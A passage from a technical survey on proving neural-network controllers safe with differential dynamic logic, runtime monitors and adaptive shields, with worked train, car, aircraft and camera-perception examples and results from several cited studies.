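Inv(x)  →  ctrlMon(x, g(x))      for every state x
```

The network has to satisfy the monitor only in states that the invariant allows, because the system never reaches any others while the model is right. A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is a state where Inv is true and the monitor is false. If none exists, Teuber and colleagues prove that

```
Start  →  [(g; plant)*] Safe
```

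where g stands for the network written as a dL program. The argument is the same induction as for the monitored loop, except that the verifier has checked the network's actions in advance. The verifier never has to analyse the motion of the system, because the dL proof has already done so.

For the train at 10 m/s with 65 metres left, an output of 0.6 m/s² is a counterexample, since the limit is about 0.47. With 45 metres left, no output is a counterexample, because the train already can't stop in time and so the invariant is false. With exactly 50 metres left, only full braking satisfies the monitor. A network will rarely output exactly −1, so clipping its output to the permitted range helps, for example by turning −1.05 into −1.

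Networks are reliable only for the kinds of input they were trained on, so Teuber and colleagues restrict the specification to a range of states. In their car-following example, the distance lies between 0 and 100. The resulting theorem covers only runs that stay within the range, so the system has to check during operation that it has not left it.

### Handling squares and nested conditions

Each neuron in the case studies' networks applies the function max(0, x), called a ReLU, so the networks are piecewise linear. Fast verifiers exist for such networks, but they accept only linear conditions in a simple form. A controller monitor usually contains squares, such as the one in the braking distance, and nested combinations of "and" and "or". General-purpose solvers accept such formulas but fail on the networks. On the larger car-following network, six of them either reached no answer or ran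 out of time or memory.

Teuber and colleagues combine the two kinds of tool in a program called NCubeV. It first encloses each nonlinear term between linear bounds. For a train travelling at 8 to 10 m/s, for example,

```
18v − 81  ≤  v²  ≤  18v − 80
```

With B = 1 m/s², these bounds determine the braking distance v²/(2B) to within half a metre.

The program then divides the possible inputs into regions where the specification has the simple form that fast verifiers need. A naive division could produce up to 39 trillion cases for one of the aircraft networks described below. NCubeV groups all conditions that apply to the same inputs, which leaves about 19,000 cases.

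A fast verifier searches each region for counterexamples. Some of those it finds are false alarms caused by the half-metre of slack. To rule these out, NCubeV replaces the network with the single linear function that it computes in a small area around each counterexample, and gives the original formula, including its squared terms, to an exact solver. For the train, the solver's only unknowns are then the distance and the speed. The combined method finds a counterexample if and only if one exists, although the running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

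### What the proofs found

The car-following networks took 47 to 300 seconds to check. The larger one, with four layers of 64 neurons, output an unsafe action in about 3% of states. Kresse and colleagues later ran this network 1,000 times and found collisions in 12.7% of runs. The collision rate can be higher because each run passes through many states, and one unsafe action can be enough to cause a collision.

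Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where NCubeV had found counterexamples. The new network was provably safe except when the cars were less than 8 centimetres apart and their relative speed was low. They suggest an emergency brake for this region. For comparison, they ran four tools, which simulate the network and the car together, on 0.009% of the states. Only one tool proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove that the car is safe for the next 0.1 seconds.

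The aircraft networks issue advisories like those of ACAS X. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 neurons. Teuber and colleagues checked the networks against the envelope that Jeannin and colleagues used for the ACAS X table. The check covered only intruders in level flight and left out the "clear of conflict" output.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Regions with counterexamples |
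|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

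In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft nearly collide. A different advisory would have prevented the near collision. The number of regions doesn't measure how often such encounters happen, since the regions differ in size and pilots rarely meet most of them.

The two positive results also assume that the intruder stays in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, a partial search found near-collisions for those two networks as well.

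The strongest argument for proof over testing is a simulated zeppelin that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. A neural network flew it for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew each gust at random, so it hardly ever produced the sequences of gusts that cause a crash. The proof has to cover even the worst sequence, because the dL model allows all of them.

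### What the proof replaces

If the proof succeeds, the controller monitor is no longer needed for that network. The safety theorem's condition on the controller's actions then holds whenever the invariant does. Prebet and colleagues point out that doing without the monitor helps in applications with no obvious fallback. It also eliminates the monitor's interventions and the jerky driving they cause.

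The plant monitor is still needed, because the proof assumes that the system moves as the model predicts. If the train slides on wet rails and the invariant becomes false, the specification allows the network to do anything, including accelerate. The system should therefore still fall back to full braking when the plant monitor raises an alarm.

The proof also treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. An action that barely passes in the proof could therefore fail in practice. VeriPhy avoids this problem because its monitor checks the number the controller produced.

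### Comparing repair, proof and a permanent guard

| Approach | Work before use | What it covers | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| repair from run-time records | recorded runs and more training | no guarantee, only evidence from the sampled runs | record and repair again |
| verification-guided repair | from 2 seconds to about an hour in the experiments | all runs from the chosen starting states | verify again, and repair if necessary |
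| proof about the network | from 47 seconds to 5.5 hours in the experiments | every state in the invariant and the chosen range | check the new network, but keep the dL proof |
| permanent guard | derive the monitor once | every action the system carries out | nothing |

The guard takes the least work when the controller changes often, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons, so their method can't yet handle a large vision network, let alone a foundation model. Verifying a network after every training step is also too slow, so *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* verifies a simple shield instead.

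*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks a certificate while the system runs, and only for states the system could reach soon, instead of proving it for all states in advance. If a vehicle needs ten seconds to stop and the monitor takes a reading every second, each check has to cover the next twelve seconds and finish within one second.

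With 20 grid points per variable, a system with eight variables has 25.6 billion points, while checking a single path through it takes about 20. In practice, the monitor has to check more than 20 because the exact path is unknown and it must cover a region around it. The guarantee also extends only to the end of the current check, so the system still needs a fallback in case the next check fails.

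When the plant changes, a guard is easier to update than a proof about the network. If the brakes weaken, the developer only has to give the guard the new braking rate. The proof assumed a fixed rate, so the developer has to repeat the check, and the network may well fail it because it was trained with the old brakes. In both car-following studies, the cars can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times what a real car manages, so none of the certified controllers would be certified for an ordinary car.

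It therefore makes sense to keep the guard on while the controller is still changing, repair the controller if the guard intervenes too often, and attempt a proof only for a version that is ready for release. If the proof fails in a few small regions, as it did for the cars less than 8 centimetres apart, the guard can stay active only in those regions.

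## When the model or the sensors are at fault

Retraining a controller doesn't help if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes or a sensor gives wrong readings. The developer first has to work out from the log whether to change the controller, the model or the sensing.

### Reading the log

A controller monitor violation can come from an aggressive controller or from a needlessly strict model. To find out which, the developer can simulate the rejected action followed by full braking. If the system still stops with room to spare under the worst conditions the developer expects, the model needs relaxing.

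If the plant monitor fires, the physical model, the sensors or the timing may be wrong. The log should therefore record the difference between predicted and measured motion for every cycle, including cycles without an alarm.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| the cycle took longer than T | slow software | the controller's code, or T in the model |
| the error has the same sign everywhere | a wrong value, such as the braking rate | the model |
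| the error has the same sign, but only in one place or in certain weather | missing physics, such as a slope or wet rails | the model |
| the error changes sign from one cycle to the next | sensor noise | the sensor, or the error the model allows for |
| a single large jump | a sensor fault, or a new object in view | the sensing, or the model's assumptions about obstacles |

Suppose the corridor robot should get 5 centimetres closer to the wall each cycle. If one reading is a centimetre too low, the robot seems to move 6 centimetres and then 4. If the motors run 20% too fast, it moves 6 centimetres every cycle. The plant monitor can't distinguish these faults by itself. It only checks whether the robot is too close, so a movement of 4 centimetres never raises an alarm.

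Clusters of violations mean little until the developer compares them with how often the system visits each place. If 80% of a train's violations happen near stations, but so do 80% of its control cycles, violations are no more likely near stations than elsewhere. The developer can also run a different controller on the same route. If the violations stay in the same place, the controller is probably not the cause. This may be the case for the waypoint-following car, since all three PD settings violated the plant monitor in 66% of cycles on the fast course.

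Some faults don't show up in the log. If the distance sensor always reads 3 centimetres too high, the error cancels out when the developer subtracts one reading from the next. Only a second sensor or a tape measure would reveal it.

### Actuator error

It is better to include an expected error in the model than to wait for the monitor's alarm. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that the fallback can recover from a plant violation, but only if it takes over at the start of the cycle in which the violation occurs. In practice, the alarm comes at the end of that cycle.

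An actuator error is modeled in the same way as the water tank's inflow error. The real value may be anywhere within Δ of the command, and the plant monitor checks whether some value in that range could have produced the observed motion.

Suppose the train's real acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.1 m/s². At 10 m/s, a coasting train might speed up to 10.1 m/s and then brake at only 0.9 m/s². It would need 66.7 metres to stop instead of 60. With 65 metres left, the original model allowed the train to accelerate at up to 0.47 m/s². The new model requires it to brake at about 0.15 m/s² or harder.

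### Sensor error

If a sensor can be wrong by up to Δ, many true states are compatible with each reading. Mitsch and Platzer treat the decision and the motion differently:

```
decision:  the action must be safe for EVERY true state
           within Δ of the reading
motion:    SOME true state within Δ of the old reading must lead,
           in the model, to a state within Δ of the new reading
```

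The action has to be safe for every compatible state because any of them could be the real one. The motion check can't require every compatible state to explain the next reading, because most of them are not the real one.

Suppose the train measures its speed exactly, but its distance only to within 3 metres. If the reading is 65 metres, the true distance is at least 62, and the highest allowed acceleration drops from 0.47 to 0.19 m/s². If the reading is 62 metres, the monitor doesn't allow the train to coast, because the true distance could be 59 metres and coasting needs at least 60. Coasting would be safe at most distances between 59 and 65 metres, but the reading doesn't rule out the unsafe ones.

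The motion check becomes looser. If the train coasts for one second from a reading of 65 metres, the next reading should be 55, but the monitor must accept anything from 49 to 61. A larger Δ therefore makes the system refuse more actions and detect fewer faults, which is a good reason to use a more accurate sensor.

Checking only pairs of readings also lets errors build up. Mitsch and Platzer show that after n cycles the true value may have drifted from the prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1), which is 66 metres after ten cycles in this example. Their remedy is a rolling estimate, which carries the possible range forward and narrows it with each reading. Here is the coasting train again:

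| Reading (m) | Range from this reading alone (m) | Range carried forward (m) | Combined range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 62 to 68 | – | 62 to 68 |
| 50 | 47 to 53 | 52 to 58 | 52 to 53 |
| 38 | 35 to 41 | 42 to 43 | none, so the monitor raises an alarm |

A check of only the last two readings would have accepted 38 metres, because it allows anything from 34 to 46. The rolling estimate also permits more actions, because after the reading of 50 metres the controller can rely on at least 52 metres instead of 47.

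Mitsch and Platzer tested monitors in simulation with random errors. With perfect sensors and imperfect actuators, the monitors classified every cycle correctly. With sensor errors, the train's monitor raised false alarms in about 2% of good cycles and the water tank's in about 7%. With one-second control cycles, a 2% rate means a false alarm about every 50 seconds, which is too often if every alarm causes full braking.

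Accounting for sensor error can also make the monitor much larger. For a robot that avoids obstacles, the monitor that handles actuator error had 275 operators. The one that handles sensor error had 10,980, because the program that simplifies formulas ran out of time.

All these guarantees presuppose honest sensor readings, meaning that the true value really is within the stated error of what the sensor reports.

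### Learning the physics during operation

A fixed error bound has to cover the worst vehicle on the worst day, so most vehicles brake earlier than they need to. Feng and colleagues instead prove a model safe for any bounds on the unknown quantities, and tighten the bounds while the system runs. In one of their examples, the train's response to a command u is unknown:

```
real acceleration  =  θ·u + φ
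```

Here θ describes how strongly the train responds, and φ is a constant disturbance. The controller only knows that θ is between θlo and θhi, and that φ is at most φhi. A safe guard has to assume the highest acceleration and the weakest braking that these bounds allow:

```
amax  =  max(θlo·u, θhi·u) + φhi
b     =  θlo·B − φhi
guard:   v·T + amax·T²/2 + (v + amax·T)²/(2b)  ≤  e − p
```

As in the earlier train model, v + amax·T must not be negative. Suppose B is 1 m/s², T is 1 second, θ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and φ is at most 0.1 m/s². At 10 m/s, the train may then coast only if it has at least 83 metres left. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.95 and 1.05 and φ to at most 0.02 m/s², 64 metres is enough. The proof stays the same because the bounds appear in it as symbols.

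The guard that Feng and colleagues print uses θhi for every command, so it underestimates the distance the train may need when braking gently. With the wider bounds and a command of −0.5 m/s², the guard requires 74 metres, but the train may need 77. Their experiments used other models, so this mistake doesn't affect the results below.

Besides the usual proofs about the invariant and the available actions, the developer has to show that the invariant never becomes stricter when a bound tightens. Otherwise, a new measurement could turn a safe state into an unsafe one. In four case studies, these and related requirements came to 32 formulas. KeYmaera X proved 27 of them with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

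### Measurements and the failure budget

To estimate θ, the train can compare its measured acceleration under two different commands. The disturbance φ cancels out:

```
θ  ≈  (difference in measured acceleration) / (difference in command)
```

Suppose each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s², and θ is estimated by comparing full braking with coasting. If the allowed risk of a wrong bound is one in a million, one pair of measurements determines θ only to within 0.34. Averaging 100 independent pairs narrows this to 0.034. If the two commands differ by only 0.1 m/s², the uncertainty is ten times as large, so data from a train that always brakes gently provide little information about its brakes.

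Each statistical update of a bound has a small probability of being wrong. The developer sets a total budget for these probabilities, and each update uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the train continues with the current bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least one minus the budget, if the model and the description of the noise are correct.

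Dividing the permitted error probability among many updates widens each update's bound only slightly. If the total must stay at one in a million, the train can make 100 updates instead of one by limiting each to one in 100 million, which makes each bound 18% wider.

An untrusted program, which can be a learned policy, decides when to update and which measurements to combine. It may know which measurements exist, but it must not see their values before choosing. Suppose it could take 100 measurements and keep the most favourable. If each has a 1% chance of giving a false bound, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

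The same measurement also can't be used in two different cycles. If the train speeds up after favourable readings, a program that later selects "measurements from before the train was fast" will pick mostly favourable ones, even though it never sees their values.

### What the adaptive shields achieved

Feng and colleagues trained controllers on four tasks with an adaptive shield, with a shield that had fixed bounds, and without a shield. In two of the tasks, a train drives on tracks with unknown slopes. The shield is given a limit on how quickly the slope can change, so nearby measurements are more informative than distant ones. In the third task, a robot has to find a bridge across a river at night. The fourth is a version of ACAS X in which the other aircraft may or may not follow the rules.

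| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| train on irregular tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| train on smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

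The figures are averages over three training runs. No controller with a shield crashed, during training or afterwards. This follows from the theorem because the simulators met its assumptions, so it is not evidence that a real train would meet them. The returns are more informative. On the single hilly track, adapting recovered about half of the return lost to the fixed shield, and in the other tasks it recovered most or all of it.

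The robot could not succeed with a fixed shield, because it could never learn where the bridge was. When it could adapt, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

Small batches of measurements worked better on irregular tracks with precise sensors, and large batches worked better on smooth tracks with noisy sensors. A learned policy did about as well as the best fixed rule in both cases. The shields added less than 15% to the training time.

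When a controller trains in many different environments, each episode has its own risk budget, and the risks add up. The trains on varying tracks had a budget of one in ten million per episode, so the total risk over 4,000 episodes is at most 0.04%.

### Choosing between several models

Sometimes the developer doesn't know which kind of model is right. A pedestrian may stay on the pavement or step into the road, for example, and no single number describes the difference. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. In every cycle:

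1. The system removes each model whose model monitor contradicts the last motion.
2. It allows only actions that satisfy the controller monitors of all the remaining models.

If one model on the list is accurate, the system never removes it, and every action satisfies that model's monitor. The system is therefore safe even while inaccurate models remain on the list.

Suppose three models put the train's braking at 0.8, 1 and 1.2 m/s². If the train coasts for one second at 10 m/s and then brakes, it needs 72.5, 60 or 51.7 metres to stop, so it may coast only if it has at least 72.5 metres left. One second of full braking instead slows it to 9.2, 9 or 8.8 m/s, and measuring that speed rules out two of the models, whereas coasting rules out none. Fulton and Platzer therefore also describe a version that favours actions that help rule out models. If every wrong model can be ruled out by a safe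 action in every state, this version eventually finds the accurate one with probability 1.

The list is built using programs that change a model and its proof together. One program adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the guards to match, while another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

They tested the method on a car whose acceleration had an unknown error that changed between episodes but stayed constant within each one. Over 1,000 training episodes, the car never crashed with this method, while under justified speculative control it crashed 204 times and earned less reward. A list of models should help most in this situation, because justified speculative control allows any action once its only model has failed.

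The guarantee has several conditions. There must always be an action that is safe under every remaining model. This is easy for a train that can brake, but an aircraft might have to climb according to one model and descend according to another. The accurate model must also allow for sensor noise, or a noisy reading could remove it.

If the list contains no accurate model, it may become empty. In the algorithm as printed, every action then counts as safe, because no monitors are left to reject it. A developer should add a rule that triggers the fallback when the list is empty.

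### Camera input

The monitors need quantities such as distance and speed, but a camera only provides pixels. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, a neural network finds the objects that matter for safety, and a monitor derived from a dL proof uses their positions to check each action. The controller still receives the whole image.

The safety theorem assumes that the network locates every relevant object to within a distance ε in every image. The guard subtracts ε from the measured distance, as it would any other sensor error. The theorem also assumes that the physics model is correct and that a safe action is always available.

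The paper calls these assumptions mild, which seems too generous. ε can cover a position error of 20 centimetres, but not a pedestrian whom the network misses altogether. The method also has no model monitor, so nothing checks during operation whether the physical behaviour matches the model.

In four simulated environments, the monitored learner took no unsafe actions, while an ordinary learner took between 3,733 and 13,983. The monitored learner earned about the same reward as the ordinary learner in three environments and almost twice as much in the fourth. The environments were flat scenes with a few easily recognised symbols, and the network had learned from a single picture of each object, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with a camera on a real street.

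Testing also cannot easily show that the error never exceeds ε. If a network makes no mistake on 3,000 independent test images, its error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A camera that takes ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour, so the network could average up to 36 errors per hour.

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to learn how likely the system is to move from one state to another and what the sensors report in each state. They don't assume a strict limit on the error. The monitor estimates the probability of an accident within a certain number of steps and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Their example is an aircraft whose cameras watch for vehicles on the runway.

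Each learned probability is a range instead of a single number, and the monitor uses the values within these ranges that give the highest risk. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, its risk estimate is never lower than the best estimate possible from the same observations. But even the best estimate can be wrong about a particular landing. This method is useful where nobody can state a firm error bound, but it estimates risk rather than proving that each action is safe.

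### Does safety still not depend on the controller?

A controller that keeps retrying may get an unsafe action past a gate that tests each action separately, as the first section explained. According to Wan and colleagues, such gates include those based on a learned critic or on random simulations of the proposed action.

How much retrying raises the risk depends on how the test's errors are related. The earlier figure of 40% for ten attempts at a 5% error rate holds if the errors are independent. The risk could be as high as 50% if no two errors coincide, and it stays at 5% if they always coincide. A 5% error rate per action therefore doesn't guarantee 5% per decision, although some gates may still achieve it.

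Their remedy of certifying the whole set of allowed actions at once takes the same form here as the rule for sensor error. The system computes a set of states that contains the true state with high probability, and allows only actions that are safe in every state in that set. If a fixed calculation selects these actions, the earlier risk bound becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the computed set, and η is still the risk that the fallback's certificate fails.

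The value of Γ has to cover all variables and all cycles together. If a system has 13 variables with independent errors and a separate 95% range for each, all the ranges are correct at once only 51% of the time.

Γ must also hold for every possible controller, which is difficult for learned perception. Suppose a team measures a camera's error rate while a cautious controller drives. If a new controller drives faster and closer to other cars, the camera will capture different images, and its error rate may rise. The team has to test the camera again, even though the monitor's formula hasn't changed. A sensor with a physical limit on its error doesn't have this problem.

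Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no gate can overcome. Suppose accelerating is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the sensors can barely distinguish the two. Let β be the probability that the gate refuses to accelerate when it is safe, and α the probability that it allows an unsafe action in the other state. Then

```
α + β + δ  ≥  1
```

where δ measures how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If a camera can't distinguish a clear track from a blocked one in fog, a gate that lets the train accelerate 90% of the time on a clear track also does so 90% of the time on a blocked one. If δ is 0.5, it still does so at least 40% of the time.

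The train can avoid this problem without better sensors. The developer might prove that the track can't be blocked, for instance because a fence keeps obstacles out. Otherwise the train can take only actions that are safe whether or not the track is blocked, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If no such action exists, it has to use the fallback.
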